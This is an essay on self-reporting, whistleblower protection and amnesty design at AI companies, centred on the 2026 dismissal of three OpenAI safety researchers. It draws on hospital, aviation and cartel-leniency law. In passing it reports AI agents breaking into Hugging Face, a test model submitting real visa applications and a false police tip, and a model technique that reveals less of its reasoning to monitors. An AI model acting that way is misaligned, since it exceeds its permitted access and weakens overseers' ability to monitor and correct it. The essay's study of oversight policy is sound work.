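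AIWI's campaign also rates companies on transparency. The lowest level requires little more than a statement that a policy exists, a general ban on retaliation and contact details. To reach the next level, a company has to publish the full policy, including who is protected, how investigations work and how to appeal. AIWI says these ratings don't measure the quality of the protection or how the company has treated people who reported in the past. A company could therefore earn a good rating for a clear policy that its staff distrust.

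None of these assessments measured that distrust. AIWI read documents, and the Future of Life Institute questioned companies, which have an interest in sounding trustworthy. In the English health service's survey, more staff said their organisation encouraged reporting than said they trusted it to treat them fairly. An AI company could ask its staff the same two questions, and also whether they know the policy exists and whether they think it covers their own mistakes.

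Records of past cases would help too. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to publish figures on how the system performs. In its 2024 letter, Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI how many reports its hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had resulted, and whether the company had penalised any employees involved, formally or informally. The answer to the last question would be especially useful to the engineer, who has to estimate how likely the company is to keep its promise.

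## What do the OpenAI dismissals of 2026 show?

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Wang says she reported her own mistake within minutes of making it. Other OpenAI staff can use these dismissals to estimate how forgiving the company is.

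### From a leak to three dismissals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehavior. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on why companies should keep it readable, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit, to investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher from another non-profit, to help read the logs.

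On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

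The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. OpenAI did not name the researchers at first. It said only that they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

The three then wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included embedding outside auditors and keeping discussion open. The next day the researchers published the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described.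 It gave no further details, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Later in the month OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### Where the accounts differ

The table compares what the researchers have said in their letter, posts and interviews with what OpenAI has said in its statements and replies to reporters.

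| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outside researchers | Talking to METR was Korbak's job; Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he sent | The three broke clear policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators |
| Signal | OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing Korbak and Balesni; Korbak calls the setting basic security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
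| An executive's email | Wang opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Reasons for dismissal | OpenAI gave reasons only orally and did not say what information they had mishandled | A thorough investigation found violations; individual employment matters are generally private |

On outside contact, both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI had let METR see internal records, so it meant some sensitive information to leave the company. The dispute is about which information, and by what route. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used "unsanctioned channels". He had talked to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, so a rule that seemed clear to the security team could have been unclear to the person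 doing the work. Applying Reason's substitution test would mean asking whether another employee in Korbak's position would also have used Signal, but nobody has said publicly how the rest of the team talked to METR.

OpenAI's final reasons for dismissing the three researchers may have little to do with the article that started the inquiry. The company has publicly accused them of mishandling information, but not of being The Information's source. The researchers deny being the source and say the article harmed their own work on an agreement between companies. Greenblatt says he never shares confidential information with reporters, but his denial does not address what OpenAI staff may have told him. Any messages that have disappeared can no longer be used as evidence for or against the researchers.

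OpenAI's appeal to privacy explains why it has told the public so little, but not why it gave the three nothing in writing, if their account is right. They already knew about their own conduct. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with specific concerns, according to KJZZ. A company may fear that a former employee will use written reasons in a lawsuit, but without those reasons, an accused person can't correct an error. The three say colleagues heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, an allegation nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

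Korbak thinks the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Some evidence counts against this. He had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was glad to be allowed to say so. That summer, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow AI development, so open criticism was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. Criticism could still have made investigators more suspicious of these three, or managers less willing to forgive them.

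The dismissals could also have resulted from mistakes rather than retaliation or espionage. Part of Balesni wishes the cause were "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer. Staff would still have reason to worry, because good intentions would not protect them from a badly run inquiry.

### An email opened by mistake

Wang's case is the closest of the three to a self-report. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing which were which. In September she opened a sensitive message addressed to the executive. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT to remove her access, and did not share the contents with anyone else. She says she had first asked IT to remove the access nearly a year earlier, when she no longer needed it,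 but nobody did, and she could not remove it herself.

She says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for *repeatedly* accessing the inbox. Opening one message by accident would be an honest error, but continuing to read messages she knew were not hers would be much worse. What happened might also fall between the two, because someone with a merged inbox could open many routine messages without noticing whose they were, and a server log might record each one as an access.

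It is unclear from OpenAI's replies which of these happened. In its first statement, the company accused the three of violating policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company did not object to the access itself. She may have meant that Wang was allowed to read the inbox but mishandled what she found there. Or OpenAI may have dismissed her mainly for something else.

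If Wang's account is complete, she did what the invented company would want its engineer to do. She noticed her slip, immediately told the person it affected, and pointed out the fault that would otherwise cause another. If OpenAI dismissed her for that slip, she may have lost her job because she reported it. If her report instead led investigators to search the mail logs and find other messages she had opened, OpenAI would have used her disclosure to find evidence against her, which the rule in *Kastigar* forbids American prosecutors to do. If OpenAI dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, her report may have had no effect on the decision.

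Wang's colleagues would draw a different lesson from each version. It would help them decide which to believe if they knew whether her mistake came before OpenAI's leak inquiry, but both date from September and neither side has given the order. Her requests to IT, her message to the executive, the mail logs and the investigators' findings could probably resolve the matter, and OpenAI presumably holds all of them. Wang could not have copied them when she left without risking an accusation of taking company documents.

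Staff have to decide what to do without seeing the records. Suppose the engineer used to see a 95% chance that her company would forgive a slip she reported. After reading about a case like Wang's at her own company, she thinks it equally likely that the dismissed colleague's account is complete or that the company had a serious reason it hasn't disclosed. In the first case she would put her chance of forgiveness at 70%, and in the second she would leave it at 95%. Her overall estimate falls to about 83%. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, reporting is worthwhile only if her chance of forgiveness is above 90%, so she now stays silent, even though she isn't convinced that her colleague's account is complete.

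### Are staff saying less?

The people who have reported a chilling effect under their own names no longer work at OpenAI. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes two other former employees who criticised the dismissals, and notes that current employees have not commented.

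The three are well placed to hear from colleagues who would not talk to a journalist. They also have an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm, and they have not said how many people contacted them or whether anyone has held back a concern. Current staff may be silent because they are afraid, because they agree with OpenAI, or because they do not want to discuss their colleagues' dismissals in public.

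OpenAI could investigate this as hospital researchers do, by detecting safety problems independently and comparing the share that staff reported before and after 1 October. Counting reports alone would be misleading, because OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that autumn, which left staff with fewer new problems to find. In an anonymous survey, staff could say whether they would tell an outside assessor about a mistake of their own. The same survey at other AI companies would provide an imperfect comparison, because their staff would also have read about the dismissals.

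Staff might keep quiet for reasons besides fear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Her account comes from a letter by members of Congress, who relied on The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI punished those employees, but a colleague who heard about the exchange might decide that a warning was not worth the trouble, even if she was sure she would not be punished.

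Staff can also learn little from the case about the limits of OpenAI's "extremely forgiving" attitude to good-faith mistakes, because they don't know what the three did to fall outside it. If OpenAI had told them, for example, that someone copied design documents to a private account, an engineer who forgot to close a connection would have less reason to worry.

Zvi argues that employees learn little from statements like this, because OpenAI would say it supported open discussion whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company needs to take steps that would hurt it if it were insincere, and to convince staff that safety advocacy played no part in the dismissals. He accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying no more about the three. It could still set out clearly, as they asked, how employees may work with outside safety organisations. He calls those rules a key early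 test.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's former employer, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. By then METR had hired Greenblatt.

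### The Aschenbrenner case

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also raised concerns about OpenAI's security with its board, and he claims this was the real reason for his dismissal. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that raising those concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

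Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also objected to his conversations about policy. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that he told a think tank and a friend he expected governments to take over the development of AGI, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner says such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. The researchers dismissed in 2026 likewise say they followed the working norms of the time. Even if both claims are right, an unwritten norm is poor protection, because a company can enforce the written rule against one person after ignoring it for everyone else.

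Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done to lose his job, whereas the three say they were given no details. Zvi thinks the 2024 explanation made OpenAI look worse, and that this might have influenced how it handled the later case. That is speculation, but a company has a motive to be vague if outsiders are likely to find its reasons weak. The vagueness is bad for reporting because staff can't avoid the conduct that led to a dismissal, even a questionable one, if they don't know what it was.

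Wang says she and her colleagues were not the first to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

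These disputes reached the news because the people involved had raised concerns, which may be why they look like a pattern. If OpenAI also dismisses staff who mishandle information but have never criticised it, those cases would attract much less attention. To find out whether it treats critics more harshly, an investigator would have to compare its treatment of staff who had and had not raised concerns but committed similar breaches. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI does not deserve to be taken at its word because it was slow to disclose several of its agents' attacks. That record is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does little to explain why the company dismissed these three people.

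### Congress and the courts

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day the story broke that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI was more cautious. He wrote that Californian law generally protects people who raise a concern with the government or inside their company, but not those who take it to a private organisation or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as withholding judgement until he knew what the researchers had shared, and with whom.

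Bullock wrote before the three had given their side. Korbak says that he talked to METR because it was his job, and that OpenAI dismissed him for concerns he had raised internally. The law is more favourable to that claim than to a right to leak, which he does not assert, but he would still have to show that the law covers his concerns and that they contributed to his dismissal. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of the three had sued.

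On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that they also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. That promise would help an employee who warns others of a danger, but not someone in Wang's position, who by her own account was disclosing a mistake with an email.

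No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December, and the signatories could not compel one while their party, the Democrats, was in the minority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. A committee that took up the case could then demand the investigators' findings and the mail logs, but it could also keep them confidential, and OpenAI's staff would then learn nothing new.

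## Can courts and regulators use what staff report?

The company's promise doesn't stop outsiders from using the engineer's account. The firm whose server the agent entered can sue, and its lawyers can then demand the incident file and question her under oath. Regulators and prosecutors have similar powers. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details help prevent the next incident but also help anyone trying to prove fault.

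Companies usually try to protect what staff report through attorney–client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, had sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court let Upjohn withhold them, but the privilege covered only what employees had told the lawyers. Investigators could still ask the same employees what had happened.

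The privilege also belongs to the company. If the engineer tells a company lawyer why the connection was open, her employer can later give a prosecutor her statement in the hope of better treatment for itself, and she can't prevent it. American lawyers normally warn employees about this before an interview, which is fair to the engineer but gives her a reason to say less.

A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit, but not those it would have written anyway. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one without any lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with four regulators and dozens of employees. An AI company that wants other teams to learn from the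 engineer's mistake also has to circulate her account, which makes it harder to protect.

### When a company would rather not know

A company that expects penalties may decide not to collect staff reports. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed this problem for firms liable for their employees' offences. Monitoring saves the firm money by deterring some offences, but it also produces evidence of those that still happen, which makes the firm more likely to be caught. If the added penalties are larger than the savings, the firm does better by monitoring less.

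Suppose an AI company has 20 serious breaches a year. Outsiders discover one in ten, and each discovery costs the company 100, so it expects to pay 200 a year. It then starts checking logs and encouraging staff to report. Breaches fall to 12, but regulators use the new records to find half of them. The company now expects to pay 600 a year, 400 more than before, even though its testing is safer.

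Employees can also foresee that a firm will be tempted to hide what it finds, because reporting offenders to the authorities would expose the firm as well. The firm's threat to report them then does not deter anyone.

Arlen and Kraakman favoured a layered penalty. A firm would always pay something for an offence, so that it had a reason to prevent offences, but it would pay much more if it had failed to monitor, investigate or report. In the example, suppose the regulator charges 10 for each breach that the company finds and reports, and keeps the penalty of 100 for the rest. If the company finds and reports all 12 breaches, it pays 120. Hiding one would cost it 50 on average instead of 10, and giving up monitoring would return its total to 200, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than 80.

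They also considered keeping the penalty unchanged but barring the authorities from using information from a firm's own monitoring. Lawmakers have tried versions of this for hospitals and aviation.

### Shields for hospitals and airlines

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of errors to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that analyse them and advise on prevention. The Act keeps these reports, and the analyses and statements prepared for them, out of civil and administrative cases and away from state licensing boards. They can be used in a criminal case only if a judge examines them privately and finds important evidence of a crime that prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere.

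The patient's notes, bills and other original records stay available, so a hospital can't hide a record by copying it into the protected system. An injured patient can still use the notes to prove that a nurse gave the wrong drug, but can't normally obtain the hospital's analysis of why the mistake happened.

The Act's protection is weaker where another law requires the report. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that the state already required hospitals to keep. If Congress copied the Act for AI companies, a later duty to report incidents could leave the most serious reports unprotected.

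European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain safety events within 72 hours and lets them report others voluntarily. Authorities and employers may not use the reports to assign blame or liability. States may not bring proceedings over an unintentional infringement they learn of only because somebody reported it, although national criminal law takes precedence.

The regulation also binds employers. An airline may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it, unless they committed wilful misconduct or showed extreme disregard of an obvious risk. A similar rule for AI companies would protect the teammates the engineer has to mention. It would also protect her from being penalised for forgetting the connection, and probably for opening it, as most of her team did.

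| Shield | What it keeps out | What it leaves available | May the employer punish the reporter's own error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney–client privilege | What staff tell company lawyers in confidence, unless the company gives up the privilege | The facts, the logs and the employee's own testimony | Yes |
| US patient safety law | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | Patients' notes, other original records and, in some courts, reports that state law requires | Yes, if the error and not the report is the reason |
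| EU aviation regulation | Use of the report to assign blame or liability | Evidence from other sources, and whatever national criminal law allows | Not on the basis of the report, except in extreme cases |

As the last column shows, the American law would do little for the engineer. It protects a nurse only from retaliation, by forbidding a hospital to dismiss her or mark her down for reporting in good faith. The European regulation also gives leniency to people who report. Because managers may not obey the regulation, it requires each state to name a body that staff can complain to.

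### Leniency for firms that confess

Other schemes let the authorities use the report but reduce the penalty for the firm that makes it. The US Justice Department adopted its current approach to price-fixing cartels in 1993. The first member to report a cartel before an investigation begins automatically escapes criminal charges if it meets the conditions.

Nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred leniency's effects from the cartels the department discovered. If leniency made cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deterred new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. He found both changes in prosecutions between 1985 and 2005. His estimates imply that the detection rate rose by about 60% and that the rate at which new cartels formed fell by about as much.

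These effects are large, but they come from one policy change in one country, and other changes in enforcement could have contributed. Cartels are also especially vulnerable to the race to confess that Landeo and Spier studied. An AI company with an open connection in its own laboratory has no partner that might confess first, though an employee could go to the authorities.

Before 2004, customers could sue a cartel member for three times their losses even if prosecutors had granted it leniency. Congress then limited damages to actual losses for firms that received leniency and helped the customers with their case. Without such a law, a firm that confesses can avoid a fine but provide the evidence for a larger private claim against itself.

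The Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy covers violations that a firm can commit alone. A firm that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, promptly discloses it and corrects it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the firm saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

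Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Disclosed violations were more likely to concern reporting and paperwork and less likely to concern emissions. Firms may be using the policy to resolve small violations while concealing large ones. They may also correct large ones without telling anyone, or commit few of them. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because it includes only violations that firms disclosed or the agency found.

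In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities that had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, were more likely to disclose violations, as were those offered immunity. Inspectors probably choose facilities with more to disclose, which could explain part of the link between enforcement and disclosure. The link still fits the condition that firms report when silence is risky.

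Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely, but less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were the least likely to follow through. Frequent inspection and leniency seem to work well together, but a promise from a company with a bad record deserves less trust.

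### From warnings to relief

In October 2026, the US government initially responded to a disclosure from Anthropic with threats. Anthropic had told it that a test model, unable to load a practice version of a government form, had found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then issued a statement to all AI companies. The task force's leaders wrote that late notification, inadequate repairs and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

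They called notification a national security duty and expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, but specified no penalties, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, Stan writes, citing Bloomberg. Two days later, Clayton said developers were responsible for what their products did, and the task force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

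Punishing late notification raises the problem that Arlen and Kraakman described. Hoefer notes that Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September, and that the police were notified in early October. A company can postpone a deadline that runs from detection by not looking for incidents, but if the deadline runs from the event, a company that searches thoroughly and finds an old incident has already missed it. The American aviation waiver reduces both problems by counting from the date when a pilot knew or should have known of the violation.

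On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guide to incident response, with ten practices. Most concern the technology, but several would create a written record of what people did. Under the guide, companies should set up channels for incoming reports, keep tamper-resistant logs and prepare an after-action report. Before restarting a system, they should document the remaining risk they accept. They should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them.

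The guide also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the engineer closed the open connection at midnight while the agent was running, it would probably qualify even if no agent had tried it, because the guide tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit such errors frequently. After making any report the law requires, companies should voluntarily share near misses with units at NIST and the NSA. They should explain what happened and the cause, which here would be the engineer's own mistake.

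According to the National Law Review, the guide does not address privilege. It is also likely to become a standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, although the agencies did not write it as legal guidance. A company that follows it would therefore record where it departed from good practice and send parts of that record to the people most likely to sue. The company could reduce this risk by sharing logs and details of repairs but keeping staff interviews separate.

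In a statement on 13 November, the day after it met at the White House, the task force urged regulators to be lenient with organisations hit by AI-powered cyberattacks. *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes its reasoning that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". The relief would last at least 12 months.

This was a request to other agencies, and accounts differ on whom it was meant to help. Citing an unnamed official, Bloomberg reported that the aim was to get AI companies to report serious security incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, citing an administration statement, instead described help for critical infrastructure providers such as banks and energy companies.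 Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes the task force on organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

That wording fits victims much better than developers. The firm whose server the engineer's agent entered might deserve relief, because AI had overwhelmed defences that were adequate a year earlier. Her company left a connection open against its own rule, so it could hardly make the same argument. If its other systems had been attacked, it might qualify as a victim of that attack, but this would not excuse what its agent did to somebody else.

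The request also leaves private claimants, state authorities and prosecutors free to act. Private claimants and state authorities don't answer to the task force, and it addressed regulators, not prosecutors. A week earlier, the Justice Department had launched a separate unit to deal with foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

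Congress could offer firmer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical information about threats and defences, and sharing it with the government doesn't forfeit privilege. CNA reported that the Act was due to expire in December 2026. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) warned in July that companies would hesitate to give a new government programme details of vulnerabilities and model behaviour if disclosure exposed them to liability. Even if Congress renews the Act, it is better suited to descriptions of software flaws than to employees' explanations of why they ignored a rule.

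### Whether the employee benefits

None of these accounts of the November request mentions employees. If a regulator decided not to fine the engineer's company, the company could still dismiss her. It might be less inclined to, because managers facing a smaller penalty have less need to show that one person was to blame. But she would be unwise to rely on that when deciding whether to report.

Leniency for a company can even make the engineer's position worse. The Justice Department's Criminal Division may decline to prosecute a company that reports its own crime, cooperates and puts things right. Cooperating includes identifying the people involved, and putting things right includes appropriately disciplining those responsible. Forgetting to close a connection would not normally be a crime, so this policy is unlikely to affect her. But a regulator that adopted the same conditions for safety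 incidents would reward her employer for breaking its promise to her.

Under the environmental audit policy, the agency can likewise recommend that prosecutors charge individual managers or employees, even when it spares their firm. The cartel policy protects employees more. When a firm qualifies by reporting before an investigation, current employees who admit their part and cooperate normally escape prosecution too. The department needs their testimony against the other cartel members, and they would have reason to obstruct a confession that protected only the firm. Their employer can still dismiss them.

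A regulator could close the gap by offering the company leniency only if it keeps its promises to staff who report. The company would then have a financial reason to treat the engineer fairly. The regulator would have to accept that the company may keep employing someone who made a serious mistake, and would need exceptions like those in the European aviation regulation.

### Why keep any penalties?

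Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, opposes a Senate bill that would limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, he notes that AI systems are finding security flaws much faster than before, and he thinks the bill could make this problem worse. He was writing about the bill, not the task force's request, but his concern applies to both because a company that expects leniency has less reason to spend money on security.

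Uren accepts short-term relief because it would be perverse to punish victims for settings that were appropriate a year ago. He would prefer a policy that also pushes organisations to adapt, for example by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI in their defences.

Victims don't receive the money from fines, so a regulator can waive a fine without taking anything from the firm whose server the agent entered. Limiting that firm's right to sue, however, would make it bear the cost of another company's mistake. Lawmakers can withhold the report from the firm and still leave it the server logs and a right to compensation, much as the patient safety law leaves an injured patient access to the medical notes.

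The studies of cartels and polluters also suggest that the success of leniency depends on the threat of penalties for those who stay silent. That threat is weak in AI. The September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies carries no penalties, and some organisations that AI models broke into during the summer never noticed the break-ins, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company that risks so little by staying silent may not report if reporting carries even a small legal risk.

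If regulators spared every company that suffers an AI-driven attack, whether or not it reports the attack, they would remove even this weak threat, and a company would gain no protection by reporting. Regulators would give companies more reason to report by forgiving only disclosed incidents and keeping the full penalty for hidden ones.

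## What would an amnesty for AI company staff have to specify?

The engineer's company could fit its amnesty promise on one page, but she would need answers to about ten questions before relying on it. The table gives one possible set of answers. Nobody has tested this combination of terms, and the figures are only examples.

| Clause | Term in the illustrative scheme |
|---|---|
| People | Employees, managers, contractors and former staff |
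| Conduct | Honest errors, risky habits, failure to speak up sooner, and incidental breaches that went no further than the concern required |
| Deadline | Five working days after the person knew or should have known what happened, and before the company asks them about it; immediately by phone if the danger is urgent |
| Completeness | Honest answers about what happened and what else may be affected; no duty to name colleagues with the same habit |
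| Exclusions | Recklessness, intent to harm, personal gain, and falsifying safety records or ordering others to |
| Penalties waived | Dismissal, demotion, lower pay or appraisals, loss of equity, and the company's own legal claims |
| Late reports | The person keeps their job and equity but may receive a warning |
| Excluded conduct | The company does not use the report as evidence and reduces the penalty, but may act on other evidence |
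| Fault record | None; the safety team keeps the name for 90 days, outside the personnel file |
| Decision | A safety lead, an engineer elected by staff and an outsider decide within ten working days |
| Appeal | An outside arbitrator, whose ruling binds the company |

### Who and what the promise covers

An amnesty covering only employees would be simplest, because the company controls their discipline, but it would leave out contractors, who also prepare tests. Anthropic's test machines, for example, reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The company can't stop contractors' own employers from punishing them. It can promise not to ask for their removal and require its suppliers to make the same promise, though some will charge more or refuse. Former staff have no job to lose, so they will care most about their shares and the company's legal claims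 against them.

The illustrative scheme sorts conduct by the categories of just culture, with published examples that the company adds to after each decision. The main alternative is a closed list of events, such as an open connection or a skipped check. Staff could predict how the company would treat anything on the list, but AI agents will exploit faults that nobody thought to include. A general category like OpenAI's "good-faith mistakes" is less predictable because managers can decide afterwards what it means.

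A 24-hour deadline would bring faster reports from some people and none from others. If the engineer hesitates, misses the deadline and loses all protection, she faces a penalty of 100 for reporting and an average of 10 for silence, so she will never report. The weaker protection for late reports keeps reporting a viable option for her, but it also makes delay less dangerous. Closing the scheme as soon as an investigation begins would be worse, because it would have excluded her on the morning when staff noticed the traffic and most needed her account.

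The company could also withdraw its promise from anyone who leaves something out, but that would deter honest people with imperfect memories. In the illustrative scheme, people lose protection only if they deliberately lie or conceal something. Some people will therefore withhold part of what they know and stay protected, because the company can't prove they remembered it. Letting the engineer leave out her colleagues' names also makes more work for the safety team, which must inspect every environment instead of asking the people she would have named.

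The hardest choice is how to treat reports that turn out to fall under an exclusion. If the company promised not to use the report, or any evidence found through it, against the person who made it, someone unsure whether she had been reckless could speak safely. But a manager could then falsify a record and confess to stop the company from using any evidence the confession led to. Under the illustrative scheme, the company can't use the report itself but can use evidence found through it. This protects someone whose mistake left no other trace, but not someone whose conduct is recorded in the logs, and the company has to explain that before anyone speaks.

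### Equity, records and the panel

Staff at a private AI company may receive much of their pay in shares that they earn over several years and can sell only when the company allows it. These shares could be worth a great deal, since AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Transformer wrote that OpenAI staff could lose lucrative payouts if the company dismissed them.

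Suppose 80 of the engineer's 100 units of penalty come from equity she would lose with her job. If the company promises "no disciplinary action" but can still dismiss her without giving a reason, she could lose all 80. The waiver therefore has to cover shares she has earned, shares she is due to earn and her right to take part in share sales. Protecting only the earned shares would cost the company less but do little for a recent hire. If the company dismisses someone within a year of their report, it should also refer the case to the panel, although a few poor performers may file reports to gain this protection.

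If the safety team deletes names after 90 days, it may not notice that the same person has left three connections open in a year. Keeping names for five years would reveal the pattern but give a manager more time to gain access to them. Whichever period it has chosen, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in that position could not safely promise to delete every report on schedule.

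A manager could decide cases faster than a panel, but might have tolerated the shortcut. Lawyers or personnel staff would be more consistent, though part of their job is to protect the company. An entirely external panel would be more independent but slower, and would need someone to explain the engineering. Whoever decides, the chief executive should sign the promise and write it into employment contracts, so that nobody can overrule the decision. The company would then have to accept that an arbitrator may sometimes make it keep someone it wanted to dismiss.

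The engineer would still have to speak before the panel decided. To reduce that risk, the company could pay for an independent lawyer to outline her case to the panel without naming her and bring back a provisional answer. This would take time, so it is better suited to reporting an old shortcut than an AI agent that is currently out of control.

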